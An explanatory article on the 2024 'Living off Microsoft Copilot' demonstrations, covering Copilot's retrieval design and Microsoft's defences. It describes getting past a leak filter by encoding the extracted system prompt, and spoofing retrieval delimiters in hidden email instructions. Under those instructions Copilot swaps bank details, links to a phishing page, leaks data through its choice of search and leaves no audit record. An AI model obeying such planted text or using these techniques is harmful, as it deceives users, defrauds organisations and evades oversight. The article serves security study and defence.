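# Michael Bargury's "Living off Microsoft Copilot" demonstrations at Black Hat 2024

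## How Microsoft 365 Copilot worked in the summer of 2024

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a workplace assistant that answers an employee's questions using that employee's emails, chats, calendar and files. On 8 August 2024, at the Black Hat USA security conference in Las Vegas, Michael Bargury showed several ways an attacker could use Copilot against its users. Some started from an account the attacker had already stolen, while others needed only an email with hidden instructions.

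Bargury is co-founder and chief technology officer of the security company Zenity. He was previously a senior security architect at Microsoft (Schwartz, *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*, 2024). His colleagues built the demonstrations, and he credits them in Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024). Tamir Ishay Sharbat made the ones in which Copilot leaks data, gives out false bank details and bypasses the rules that protect sensitive content. Gal Malka made the one that steers a user to a fake website, and Lana Salameh made the two that write deceptive messages from a stolen account. All were proofs of concept, and Lazzaro pointed out in *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’* (2024) that they were not evidence of criminals using Copilot this way.

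Zenity also sells protection against such attacks. On its product page, *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the company offers to monitor how employees use the assistant and to detect attacks on it in real time. That is a good reason to ask how the team knew how Copilot worked internally, and the team published much of the work behind its claims.

### From question to answer

An employee might ask Copilot how many days of holiday the company allows. The language model behind Copilot (GPT-4 Turbo at the time, made by OpenAI and hosted by Microsoft) was not trained on the company's holiday policy, so any answer it produced on its own would be a guess. Copilot therefore used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds text relevant to the question and adds it to the model's input before the model answers.

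Zenity Labs' *Inside Microsoft 365 Copilot*, following Microsoft's own account, describes how Copilot handled a question. The user asked it in Teams, Word or another Microsoft program, and Copilot then queried Microsoft Graph, the gateway through which Microsoft's products reach an organisation's data. By default, that meant emails, Teams messages, calendar invitations, contacts, SharePoint sites and OneDrive files, according to Bargury's follow-up to the talk, Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024). (RCE normally stands for remote code execution, which means an outsider running code on someone else's machine.) Copilot searched by meaning as well as by keyword. An index stored each passage as a list of numbers, with passages of similar meaning close together, so a question about "holiday" could turn up a document that only mentioned "annual leave".

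According to Microsoft, Copilot searches only data that the employee already has permission to open. Lazzaro reported that Bargury got Copilot to relay information the user had no permission to view, but no demonstration on Zenity's list matches that. The closest one concerns confidentiality labels and leak-prevention rules, which are a different control from permissions.

Copilot could also search the web if both the organisation's administrators and the user had switched this on. It used only what Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had stored about a page and never visited the page. According to Zenity Labs, this restriction was meant to prevent exfiltration, the removal of data from an organisation to an attacker. A program that visits a website can send stolen text out in the address it requests.

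Copilot then assembles the model's input. In Zenity Labs' *A Look Inside Microsoft Copilot’s RAG System*, Sharbat gives the order as system prompt, user's question, then retrieved files. The system prompt is the developer's standing text, which tells the model what it is and how to behave. All three parts reach the model as one continuous input. The model writes an answer, Microsoft's software checks it for safety, security and privacy, and the employee gets a reply about holidays with links to its sources.

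Copilot could search more than once for a single question, with later searches depending on what earlier ones returned. Organisations could also add plugins that let Copilot take actions, such as sending an email or changing a customer record. A component called the orchestrator selected plugins by comparing their written descriptions with the question and any text the search had returned, so retrieved text could affect what Copilot did next as well as what it wrote.

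### Why retrieved text can act as an instruction

A developer intends the three parts of the input to do different jobs. The system prompt sets the rules, the question sets the task, and the holiday policy supplies information. Nothing in the model enforces this division. It receives all three as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next token. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model there is no "data" and there are no "instructions", only the next token. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) traces the same weakness to the attention mechanism, which weighs tokens against one another. It processes every token the same way, whether the token came from the user or from a retrieved document, so a sentence phrased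 as a command can steer the output from either source.

Exploiting this is called prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the assistant and tries to override its standing instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker without access to the assistant places instructions in content that it will read for someone else. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect kind, naming email as a way to deliver it and Microsoft 365 Copilot as one of the products arriving without adequate safeguards.

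Developers can mark where one part of the input stops and the next begins, which helps, but the marks are themselves text that the model reads. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such delimiters and warnings as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. Anyone studying Copilot in 2024 therefore had an obvious reason to find out how Microsoft had marked the parts.

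### What Zenity worked out

Microsoft had published Copilot's general design but not the text that the model received. Zenity's researchers obtained that text mostly by getting Copilot to print it. They described the results in a series of posts, most of them dated July and August 2024 in Zenity Labs' archive.

Zenity Labs' researchers began by trying to extract the system prompt. *Stealing Copilot's System Prompt* describes a first attempt in which Copilot started to print the text, but then the whole reply vanished. The researchers guessed that a separate filter had detected the leak. The same filter let an encoded version through. The recovered text named two functions the model could call, one to search the organisation's data and one to fetch hints about how to respond. It also told the model to refuse to discuss its instructions and to rely on search for anything about the organisation.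 The team later found that this was not the complete system prompt.

Sharbat then turned to the retrieved files. He found that each came with a short header with details such as its title, type and time of last modification, followed by the marker "Snippet" and the contents. He reports a similar pattern for the other sources in *How Copilot Reads Your Emails and Teams Messages*, which Zenity Labs published on 29 July. An email came with the sender's name and address, the time of receipt and a label identifying it as an email. A Teams message looked similar but had an extra field for the sender.

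Language models readily invent plausible text, and a made-up header would look much like a real one. Sharbat raised this problem himself. He had run nearly the same request tens of times, and most of the output was close to random. But one run printed the contents of a test file, along with a file type and modification time that matched the real file. A model that had not been given those details would have been unlikely to guess the right time. The output also contained the name of the search function that the team had already seen in the system prompt. He then reworded the request to see whether the finding would repeat, and Copilot printed the metadata and the "Snippet" marker again.

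This evidence is decent but has limits. The second request included a term from the first disclosure, so the two results were not fully independent, and a model may not reproduce its input character for character. The matching details still make it hard to doubt that Copilot gave the model file metadata, though the exact layout is less certain. The system prompt also has some outside support. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Generated Images Accessible Without Authentication*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, also reports that an earlier version of the prompt had a single tool for searching the organisation's data.

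Sharbat compared the markers to the quotation marks used in SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. An attacker who knows the markers can write text that seems to end one part of the input and start another. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous, because a programmer can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. No equivalent exists for a language model. Both can be right, since knowing Copilot's markers would help an attacker write a convincing forgery, but keeping them secret or changing them would not have fixed the vulnerability.

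Anyone in the world could get text into Copilot's input by emailing a user in an organisation's tenant, its area within Microsoft's cloud. The recipient did not have to open the email, because Copilot fetched emails by default, according to TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections* (2024). Teams also let people message users in other tenants, and Copilot could read such a message before the recipient had accepted it. Bargury lists calendar invitations as a third route. The talk's slides, Black Hat's *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, add that Copilot did not distinguish outside messages from inside ones, and illustrate this with a real and a fake employee of the same name.

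The evidence about references is stronger because it did not depend on the model's description of itself. Sharbat and Malka examined the network traffic between Copilot's servers and the program on the user's screen for Zenity Labs' *Phantom References in Microsoft Copilot*, published three days after the talk. Each message held a visible version of the answer, which contained a finished link, and a hidden version, which contained only a short numbered marker. The number gave a source's place in the list of material that Copilot had processed. According to the slides, the details needed to display a reference went to the user's program and never to the model.

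The model wrote a number, and the program turned it into a credible-looking link. Sharbat and Malka could get Copilot to print references it would otherwise have left out and put them where they liked, but only for sources already among the retrieved material. A reference in Copilot's answer therefore showed that a source had been retrieved, but not that the sentence beside it came from that source. An attacker could use this to make a false answer look well supported.

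### The protections in place

Microsoft had not left Copilot undefended. The slides number eight protections:

1. Users could not upload files directly into the chat.
2. Copilot deflected questions it classed as bad.
3. It could end a conversation.
4. Its answers inherited the sensitivity labels of their sources. A sensitivity label is a confidentiality mark on a file.
5. Its access to the internet went through Bing alone.
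6. Its answers contained no links or images, apart from the references.
7. It could disengage. (The slides give little more than the word, in the part about getting the model to drop its instructions.)
8. It distrusted everyone, its own output included. The filter that wiped the leaked system prompt fits this description.

Bargury put the number of mechanisms at ten in both his follow-up article and an interview with Schwartz, but did not list them in either. He told Schwartz that they scan what goes into Copilot, what comes out and many steps in between.

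The eight defences work in different ways. Deflection, disengagement and the output filter all depend on recognising bad text, which can fail, as the encoded system prompt had already shown. The limits on web access, links and images don't prevent manipulation, but they leave a manipulated model fewer ways to send data out. The block on uploads kept out malicious text in uploaded files, but such text could still arrive through email and Teams. Microsoft has since removed that block. Its current support page, *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt*, lists attached files among Copilot's sources, alongside the emails, chats and meetings it already used.

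Label inheritance mattered most to companies worried about leaks. According to Microsoft, if an answer drew on several labelled files, new content took the label with the highest priority. References to the files kept their labels, which appeared in the chat and in the audit log. Data loss prevention tools, which detect or block the movement of sensitive data, could act on these labels. The log recorded which files Copilot had opened and which plugins it had run, but not the text of the conversation.

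All of this worked only where a label existed. According to the slides, organisations do not label everything, and Teams messages never carry labels. Practical 365's *Some Information Security Considerations to Note Before Deployment Begins*, however, says that labels can protect Teams meetings and chats, but that Copilot did not recognise them. Either way, a password pasted into a chat could appear in an answer with no label.

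## What an intruder with a stolen account could do

An attacker is "living off the land" when they use tools the victim already has instead of bringing their own. These tools attract less attention because they run all day anyway, while unfamiliar software can set off an alarm. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) gives two common examples: misused remote-access software and scripts in PowerShell, the command language built into Windows. Bargury's talk applied the idea to Copilot. Three of the demonstrations were post-compromise, meaning they began after the attacker had taken control of an employee's account. A dishonest employee could have done the same things from their own account.

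None of the three demonstrations needed indirect prompt injection, because an intruder signed in as an employee can type directly to Copilot and get the same answers the employee would.

### LOLCopilot

At the conference, Zenity released LOLCopilot, a program that sends questions to Copilot and collects the answers without anyone opening the chat window. "LOL" stands for "living off the land". The program worked with Copilot's default settings. It is part of *Power Pwn*, a larger toolset that is still public on GitHub and is described there as both offensive and defensive.

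Zenity Labs' *Research Drop for Hacker Summer Camp 2024* (2024) lists three modules. The first, "whoami", is named after a standard command that prints the logged-in user's name. It gets Copilot to identify the account owner's closest collaborators, their documents and any password-reset emails. The second, "dump", collects the material that whoami has found, bypassing data loss prevention. The third writes spear-phishing messages, each tailored to deceive one recipient, for everyone who has recently worked with the victim.

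Some press accounts overstated what LOLCopilot could do. Schwartz wrote that Bargury could use it to hide a tag in an email and replace a bank account number in Copilot's answer. That was a separate demonstration, which started from an outsider's email and needed no stolen account. Zenity Labs lists the two kinds of attack separately and mentions the toolset only alongside the automated spear phishing. Schwartz also called the hidden tag a direct prompt injection, although instructions that arrive by email are indirect. Windows Central described LOLCopilot as a spear-phishing attack on Copilot, but the intended targets were the victim's colleagues. Zenity's own publicity contributed to some of this confusion. The talk's abstract described a tool that would do "all of the above", after a list that included planting a backdoor in other people's Copilot conversations.

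### Kris, Jane and the missing file

Zenity Labs' *Phishing is Dead, Long Live Spear Phishing* gives an example in which the attacker controls the account of an employee called Kris. The attacker first asks Copilot who Kris works with most, and Copilot names Jane Smith and an account called Admin. The attacker then asks for each one's email address and latest dealings with Kris. The answers show that Jane is waiting for Kris to send her a file of company guidelines. The attacker asks who else is on the conversation and learns of a group called the Lions Team. Finally, the attacker asks Copilot to draft an email to Jane.

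After Copilot writes the draft, the attacker copies it, adds the Lions Team as recipients, attaches a malicious file named after the guidelines and sends the message from Kris's account. Copilot does not create the file or send the email. According to its system prompt, shown on the Black Hat slides, its actions were limited to the chat box. In the automated version, a script asks Copilot the questions, extracts its answers and sends the emails to one collaborator after another.

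Jane has little reason to be suspicious, because the email comes from a colleague's real account, sounds like Kris and delivers a file she is expecting.

In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) sent a university workforce of about 9,000 simulated phishing emails that appeared to come from inside the university. Emails written by a language model worked as well as those written by communications professionals, and better when they played on current events at the university. The researchers also questioned 34 people who had entered their details. They had been swayed mainly by who the sender was, how relevant the email seemed and how urgent it sounded.

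An attacker with a stolen account can already write as a trusted sender without Copilot. Copilot can help make the message relevant, for example by finding that Jane is expecting a file. It is less clear how much an attacker needs that help. Bethany and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ho and colleagues of 113 million emails from 92 organisations, which found that most attackers writing from stolen accounts sent generic messages and still took over a good number of further accounts.

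Bargury's argument was mainly about speed. Thurrott's *Security Researcher Demos Microsoft Copilot Flaws at Black Hat Conference* (2024) repeats his claim to Wired that a hacker would spend days on the right email but could generate hundreds this way in a few minutes. Yet when TechTarget asked how he would keep LOLCopilot away from criminals, he answered that Zenity had made it "explicitly very slow". Both statements can be true if the first is about the method and the second is about the released program. In that case, the program is not evidence for the speed he claimed, and Zenity's written example has only two collaborators and no timings. The delay was also a fairly weak safeguard, because the source code is public and a competent programmer could probably remove the delay.

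### Reading files without a record

Sharbat's post-compromise demonstration got Copilot to reveal sensitive content without the sensitivity label it should have inherited and, in Zenity's words, "without leaving a trace". According to Windows Central, the bypass involved getting Copilot to omit references to the original files. Microsoft's controls were built around files, so they could do little about an answer that didn't reference one.

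The intruder could read only files that the account's owner could already open. But nobody would notice the intruder reading them this way, because an administrator who checked the audit log afterwards would not find the files listed.

Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, came across the same gap in the log a year later. On 4 July 2025 he was testing a new product feature that relied on Microsoft's audit log when he noticed that Copilot sometimes used a file without the log showing it. He then found that he could make this happen on request, with any file. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he stresses that he had not been looking for a vulnerability. Ordinary users could have triggered it by accident, so a company's log might be wrong even if nobody had attacked the company.

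Korman reported the problem to Microsoft immediately. By 10 July, Copilot's behaviour had changed, though Microsoft's tracker still listed staff as trying to reproduce the fault. On 2 August, Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish the day after that. His article appeared on 19 August.

Korman also asked when Microsoft would issue a CVE number, the public identifier that lets security teams track a vulnerability. Microsoft replied that it issued these only when customers had to do something to protect themselves, and this fix would reach them automatically. Korman pointed out that Microsoft's published policy was different. Microsoft then said it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical", which put it below the threshold. Korman concedes in a footnote that this second explanation fits the policy, though he thinks the policy is wrong. According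 to heise's *AI assistant* (2025), Microsoft adopted the policy in the name of transparency after attackers stole a master key to its Azure cloud.

In a call on 14 August, Microsoft told Korman that it had no plans to disclose the problem to customers. He objected that some of them rely on the log to meet legal duties, such as those for American health records, and that courts use audit logs as evidence. The decision not to tell customers seems to me the weakest part of Microsoft's handling.

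 A fix corrects future records, but customers who never hear of the gap will go on trusting the old ones.

The fix seems to have worked. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes a test in which the writer had Copilot summarise a document about the audit problem under the conditions that used to trigger it. The audit record now listed the files Copilot had read.

After publishing, Korman added an update saying that Bargury had found and disclosed the same problem a year earlier. There is good evidence that Bargury showed it publicly. Zenity advertised access without a trace in its list of demonstrations, and Schwartz reported on the day of the talk that attackers could take data "without producing logs". heise also traces the problem to the 2024 talk. What Bargury told Microsoft in private is less certain. Thurrott says Bargury disclosed the flaws he found to the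 company but does not list them, so the claim that he reported this one rests mostly on Korman's update.

It's also possible that Microsoft closed the gap in 2024 and later let it reopen, although Korman believes Microsoft never fixed it. Something similar happened in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom assistants. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering Agent Logging Gaps In Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Microsoft had restored logging for four kinds of administrative event by October 2025, but logging for two of them later became unreliable again.

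### Whether Zenity should have released the tool

Zenity presented LOLCopilot as a tool for ethical hackers, who attack an organisation with its consent to find its weaknesses. A company could use it to test the attacks on its own tenant rather than rely on Zenity's or Microsoft's account of the risk. Zenity also published advice on detection, and Bargury had contacted Microsoft first. A writer in Lawfare argues more broadly that publishing uncomfortable findings is not malicious, and that legal threats make honest researchers hesitate when defenders need them to act quickly.

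The Stack counted LOLCopilot as part of a growing supply of free tools for attackers. A 2026 case described by The Next Web gives reason to worry about that supply. A researcher published code for exploiting Microsoft's antivirus engine and disk-encryption tool without giving the company time to fix them, and attackers later used some of those flaws. Bargury did give Microsoft notice, but that helps only if the company then fixes the problem.

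The whoami and spear-phishing modules are fairly easy to defend, because they automate questions an intruder could think of and type. The dump module is harder to justify because it used the leak-prevention bypass, and if Korman is right, the logging part of that weakness stayed open for another year. But a public demonstration at a major conference did not get it fixed, so keeping quiet probably would not have worked better.

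### What Copilot adds for an intruder

Phillip Misner, Microsoft's head of AI incident detection and response, responded in a statement quoted by Thurrott that abusing AI after a compromise carries risks similar to those of other post-compromise techniques, and that prevention and monitoring help to stop it. The statement does not cover attacks by an outsider who only sends an email.

He was right about permissions, since an intruder with Kris's account can already search the mailbox, open shared files and read Teams chats. Bethany and colleagues describe a real incident that affected seven accounts at their university, and they mention no AI assistant. The attackers targeted senior people, hid their activity with inbox rules and aimed to divert payments to an overseas account.

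In 2026, Barracuda, which sells email security, staged a similar attack with Copilot in its own lab. Starting from one employee's account, its team used Copilot to hide sign-in warnings, learn how the company was organised and draft an email to the chief executive. A link in that email led through a server that captured the chief executive's login session. The team then had Copilot search the chief executive's mailbox, where it found a pending $247,500 payment, and draft a message asking the finance team to change the bank details. Barracuda concluded that Copilot made an attacker much faster and more effective, though it created no new privileges.

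SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Email AI Assistants Could Help Attackers Hijack Accounts* notes that everything in this simulation worked in the researchers' favor, and that taking over the first account is the hardest part. Barracuda did not compare Copilot with an attacker working by hand, so the test does not show how much time Copilot saved. In the test, Copilot created the inbox rule itself, whereas in 2024 its system prompt had confined it to the chat box.

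Speed matters to an intruder because a single login alert can end the attack. Months of email take a person a long time to read, but Copilot can pick out the useful parts in seconds. Microsoft's later *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* similarly says that attackers have the same objectives as before, but that AI has increased the speed and scale of their work. Working fast can also expose an intruder. Zenity Labs advises defenders to watch for unusual API traffic (requests from programs) and repetitive Copilot conversations. These checks would catch a script running through a contact list more easily than a person typing four questions about Jane.

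Misner's comparison does not hold for the audit log. Microsoft's log records a file that an intruder opens in the ordinary way, but it could fail to name the same file when the intruder read it through Copilot. This left less information for monitoring, which was half of the remedy Misner recommended.

Bargury did not claim at this stage that Copilot gave an attacker a way in. A "halftime score" on Black Hat's slides listed profiling the user and bypassing data loss prevention from a compromised account as successes, and initial access and data exfiltration as failures. The exfiltration failure presumably means that Copilot itself could not yet send data out, since an intruder reading its answers on a screen already has the data. The spear-phishing demonstration added a third success, but both failures remained listed.

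## What an outsider could do with one email

Bargury's talk then turned to the two failures still on the scoreboard. On one slide, a chief executive accepts the risk because Copilot is "only internal after all", and the next slide reads "challenge accepted". Each demonstration that followed began with an email from outside the organisation and used no stolen account. The email contained instructions for Copilot that were hidden from the recipient.

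Bargury called the result remote Copilot execution, by analogy with remote code execution. The Black Hat slides list three conditions for it: a way in, a jailbreak (text that overrides a model's standing instructions), and a way out or some other way to cause harm.

### How far the comparison with remote code execution goes

In remote code execution, an outsider sends data to a program, a flaw makes the program run that data as code, and the code does something damaging. Zenity Labs describes an attack on Copilot with the same three steps. The outsider's text enters the material Copilot reads, the model treats the text as instructions, and Copilot does the damage using its own abilities.

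The slides considered three routes into Copilot: what the user types, what a web search returns and what the organisation's own data contains. They marked two of these as needing social engineering (tricking a person into helping). The talk continued with the organisation's data because anyone could add to it by sending an email, even if the recipient never opened it.

Copilot read the email only when the user asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve it, so the attacker had to guess roughly what the user would ask and then wait. Some code-execution attacks also have to wait until somebody opens a file, but many work as soon as the data arrives.

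In this comparison, the jailbreak corresponds to the moment when a program runs data as code. That makes the attack sound more dependable than it was, because a processor carries out injected code exactly as written, whereas planted text only makes a language model more likely to produce the output the attacker wants. Like the analogy with SQL injection, the comparison also makes the problem sound easier to fix. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, which discussed Copilot in 2026, reports that indirect prompt injection still has no deterministic fix (one that works every time) and recommends limiting what an assistant can do. Bargury estimated that if Microsoft blocked his jailbreak, finding another would take a few minutes on average and a few hours at most.

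Bargury classed remote Copilot execution as a flaw in the application and not in the language model, which is only partly right. Microsoft decided what text reached the model and what the model could do with it. But the confusion between data and instructions arises inside the model, and Microsoft could not have removed that confusion by rewriting the software around the model.

The comparison is weakest on harm. Injected code can usually do whatever the program it runs in can do, which often includes installing more software. Copilot could search, write an answer and run any plugins the organisation had added. According to the slides, plugins depended on the user's choices and Copilot's web search was "no real" browsing. Bargury told Schwartz that he could take full control of every action Copilot performed for a user, yet none of the three demonstrations ran a plugin. In each, a person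 had to complete the attack by making a payment, entering a password or clicking a link. For the victim, this was closer to phishing than to a break-in, except that the deception came in an answer from an assistant the victim already used and trusted.

### How the planted message worked

An email in a full mailbox has no effect until Copilot retrieves it. Sharbat used RAG poisoning, which means planting content that the assistant will retrieve for a particular question and that leads it to give the attacker's chosen answer. Copilot searched by meaning, so text that closely resembled the expected question would rank high in the results.

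Zenity Labs' *RAG Poisoning* describes a test of this step alone, using false information but no hidden instructions. A dishonest employee called Jane wants her colleague Kris to believe that Microsoft has named Tamir Sharbat its next chief executive. She has a chatbot write a passage likely to lead a model to that answer, puts it in a Word file and shares the file with Kris. He doesn't know the file exists, but when he asks Copilot who Microsoft's next chief executive is, it names Sharbat.

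This trial had obvious gaps as a model of an outsider's attack. Jane belonged to the same tenant as Kris, so her file went into his search results without his accepting it. Copilot's answer also cited it and named Jane as the file's author. Sharbat's statement that Copilot would "definitely" retrieve such a file is too strong, because a planted file competes with everything else the user has on the same subject.

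The later versions added instructions. Copilot put each retrieved passage in quotation marks after a fixed marker. Sharbat's document imitated this format but closed the quotation early, so the text that followed appeared to be outside the retrieved passage. He explains that this made the extra text ambiguous, and Copilot was therefore more likely to treat it as instructions.

The extra text was written as a correction from the user, withdrawing the original question and giving Copilot a new task. It also exploited a rule in Copilot's system prompt against harmful content by describing an answer to the original question as hurtful to the user.

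The last part of the message controlled which reference appeared. Copilot could cite only what it had retrieved, so the attacker could tell it to cite a genuine file that suited the lie, as in the bank-details demonstration. The attacker could also have Copilot run a search that added the attacker's own website to the retrieved sources, as in the false login page demonstration.

### How reliable it was

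Sharbat developed the instructions on a harmless task, making Copilot print ten emojis. Zenity Labs' *Indirect Prompt Injection* starts with the easiest case, in which he asked Copilot to summarise a named document containing the instructions, and Copilot printed the emojis. He acknowledged that this was far from a real attack, since he knew the question in advance and had told Copilot which file to read.

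He then wrote a document aimed at a question about katanas (Japanese swords), and asked the question without mentioning the document. This worked too, and he thought he had finished.

When Bargury aimed the same kind of document at the first important question, a request for the bank details of a company called Gamma, Copilot ignored it and gave the correct details from the genuine Excel file. The planted document still seems to have asked only for emojis, so Copilot did not yet have to choose between two account numbers. The attempt probably failed because a real file already answered the question about Gamma, whereas nothing in the post suggests that the test account held another document about katanas.

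Sharbat borrowed a fix from earlier work on GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and addressed Copilot by name in the instructions. The emojis came back, but Microsoft's software sometimes blocked the reply. He replaced the name with a detail from the system prompt that identified Copilot indirectly, and the blocking apparently stopped. He called this version robust and reported that it worked even when the results included other files.

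A second Zenity Labs post, also with the main title *Indirect Prompt Injection*, went beyond emojis. Asked about Gamma, Copilot talked about Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and in another trial it searched the web for basketball champions. In a third, it carried out the planted assignment but still mentioned Gamma in its answer. Sharbat counted this as a success and invited readers to perfect it. The third result fits poorly with Bargury's claim that the team could control "every character" of Copilot's output.

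Zenity published no success rates over repeated trials, either for these experiments or for the conference demonstrations. "Robust" and "consistently" are the researchers' impressions after much adjustment in their own test accounts. The recorded demonstrations show that the attacks could work, but not how often one would work on a stranger's mailbox, where the attacker can't see what else Copilot retrieves or revise the message after a failure.

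### Replacing a supplier's bank details

In the first demonstration, an employee asks Copilot for the bank details of a supplier, TechCorp Solutions. The attacker has already sent an email that looks harmless but has text hidden in its code. The hidden text resembles the employee's question, supplies a false account at a Swiss bank, and directs Copilot to use only this information while citing a different source. Copilot then gives the employee the attacker's account number and cites the company's genuine file.

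Copilot's answer pointed away from the malicious email. Bargury told Schwartz that the reference still led to valid information the victim had created. This made the result harder to spot than in Lazzaro's description, where Copilot finds the email and presents it as a trusted source. A familiar file name would reassure an employee, but opening the file and comparing the numbers would reveal the fraud. The slides are sarcastic about how often people do that.

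The victim had to ask a question close to the one the attacker expected, accept the answer and send the money. Copilot needed access to email, which it had by default, but the planted instructions did not require a web search. This demonstration therefore depended less on settings than the other two.

The attacker had to know or guess that the company paid TechCorp and that someone would ask Copilot for the account number. They may not have needed any prior knowledge of the organisation's systems, as Zenity Labs claimed. The genuine file also had to be among the results, or Copilot would have had no legitimate source to cite.

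Another reason to doubt that the message would have worked unchanged elsewhere is that it identified the reference by its position in Copilot's list of sources, which could vary with the contents of the mailbox. The message also included an instruction not to welcome a fictional new colleague. This looks like a fix for unrelated material that had been turning up in the answers, though the slides don't explain it.

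### Leading the user to a false login page

In Malka's demonstration, the user asks Copilot something an administrator might ask, how to reach the control panel for Power Platform, Microsoft's set of tools for building business apps. The planted email resembles an answer. Its hidden instructions make Copilot search the web for a site the attacker controls, leave the search results out of its answer, and show a short invitation to open the control panel, with a reference that links to the attacker's site. A fake Microsoft login page there collects any password the user enters.

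The web search was necessary because it made the site a source that Copilot could cite. The attacker had to set up the site and get Bing to list it beforehand.

Copilot could only supply a link to the phishing page, so the victim still had to click it and type in a password, but did not have to open the email or click anything in it. Press accounts blurred this. TechTarget reported that the password theft took place "all within the Copilot chatbot itself", and Schwartz wrote that attackers could lead people to phishing sites even if they did not open emails or click on links.

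Web search also had to be on, and the sources disagree about whether it was on by default. Sharbat's second post on indirect prompt injection says it was off until the user turned it on. Microsoft's *Copilot responses improved with web content* (2024), a notice to administrators dated 1 March, probably explains why the sources disagree. The setting had been on by default for organisations but off by default for individual users. From late March, Microsoft would turn it on for existing and new users unless an administrator had disabled it for the whole organisation.

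Microsoft's online documentation at the end of July, about a week before the talk, also listed both settings as on by default. Microsoft is the more reliable source on its own defaults, and Sharbat may have been describing an older setup. An organisation that had left the settings alone was therefore probably exposed to this attack by the time of the talk. An administrator could prevent this version of the attack by turning web search off for everyone, and a user could turn it off for a single question. The feature is still optional, with controls for both administrators and users.

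### Leaking an answer through Bing

The third demonstration showed data exfiltration, the other failure on the scoreboard. The user asks Copilot to summarise their email, which is the first suggestion in Microsoft's list of ready-made questions. The attacker can guess this request much more easily than the one in the bank-details case, because almost anyone might make it and the attacker doesn't need a supplier's name. Copilot reads the planted message along with the rest of the mail, and the hidden instructions make it search the user's files for the answer to a different question, whether Microsoft's earnings for the third quarter of 2024 were above $53 billion.

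Copilot could not open a website, so it could not send the answer to the attacker directly, but it could choose a web search based on what it had found. The programmer Simon Willison described the method when he linked to the recording from Zenity Labs. Copilot was told to search for one existing page on Bargury's website if the answer was yes and another if it was no. It then offered the resulting link to the user as the way to read the email summary.

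The information got out when the user clicked the link, not during Copilot's search, which did not reach the website itself. The site's owner could see which of the two pages the user had requested and work out the answer from that. Neither address contained an earnings figure or any text from the user's files, so a filter looking for confidential text in outgoing searches would have found nothing.

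In his follow-up article, Bargury says that he could get data out "through the choice of search" and doesn't mention a click. Bing did receive the query without a click, but Bing belongs to Microsoft, which says it separated the queries from the user's and organisation's identities and didn't share them with advertisers. An outside attacker would have needed another way to observe the search. In the version Willison described, the victim had to ask for the summary and then click. Web search also had to be on, and both pages had to be listed in Bing already.

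The demonstration also went beyond what Microsoft's documentation led customers to expect. According to the documentation, data from a document might influence a web query when the user was working in an Office program or had named the document in the question. Here the user asked only about email, but a file they had not mentioned determined which search Copilot ran.

A yes-or-no answer is one bit of information. A link chosen from a set of *N* pages can carry up to log₂ *N* bits, so two pages give one bit and four give two. One bit is far less than the contents of a file, but it can be valuable if it answers the right question. For example, someone who learned before publication that a company's earnings had passed a certain level could trade on it.

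The slides are somewhat confusing about the amount of information. One slide, shortly before the planted message for this demonstration, reads "17 bits of information!" Seventeen bits would distinguish 2¹⁷, or 131,072, possibilities. Sending that much in a single click by Willison's method would require 131,072 pages already listed in Bing, while asking one yes-or-no question at a time would require 17 successful rounds.

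It is unclear from the slides what the number measures. It could be the capacity of a larger set of pages, or the size of some other leak. The planted message on the slides differs slightly from the one Willison quoted, since it has Copilot convert the answer to binary and put it into the address it searches for. That might be a way to leak longer answers, but the question in the message is still a yes-or-no one about earnings, so the documented leak is one bit, obtained with the victim's click.

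## Microsoft's defences and later attacks on Copilot, 2024 to 2026

Bargury reported the email attacks to Microsoft before he presented them. In his follow-up article for Zenity Labs, he described Microsoft's security teams as highly engaged and working with them as "very positive". They were still working on mitigations when he wrote, and the attack still worked on 11 August, three days after the talk. According to Bargury, none of Microsoft's existing controls blocked or detected it, including its data-governance suite, Purview, and its detector for injected instructions, Prompt Shields.

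His article gives no vulnerability number and no date for a fix. Microsoft's main public account of its defences, published eleven months later, credits a different researcher's report and doesn't mention Zenity's. The missing number proves little, because Microsoft described a restrictive policy on such numbers to Korman in 2025. Microsoft may well have blocked the exact messages shown on stage, but neither his article nor Microsoft's account says so.

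Bargury mainly criticised how hard Copilot was to monitor. He called it a "black box" that customers could not monitor properly without buying another product that only Microsoft could sell. Outside security companies had to reverse-engineer Copilot before they could protect it. Zenity is one of those companies, so it had a commercial interest in the complaint, but the gap that Korman later found in the audit log supports the complaint.

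Bargury predicted that Microsoft would keep investing in Copilot's security, but that attacks of this kind would continue as long as AI applications lacked a strong boundary between data and instructions.

### Microsoft's layered defence

Microsoft accepted much of Bargury's premise in its July 2025 article *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. The article describes indirect prompt injection as an inherent risk of modern language models and one of the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerability reports Microsoft receives.

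The article divides defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed but will miss some attempts, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the language model does. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences, but says that nobody yet knows how to detect injected instructions with certainty.

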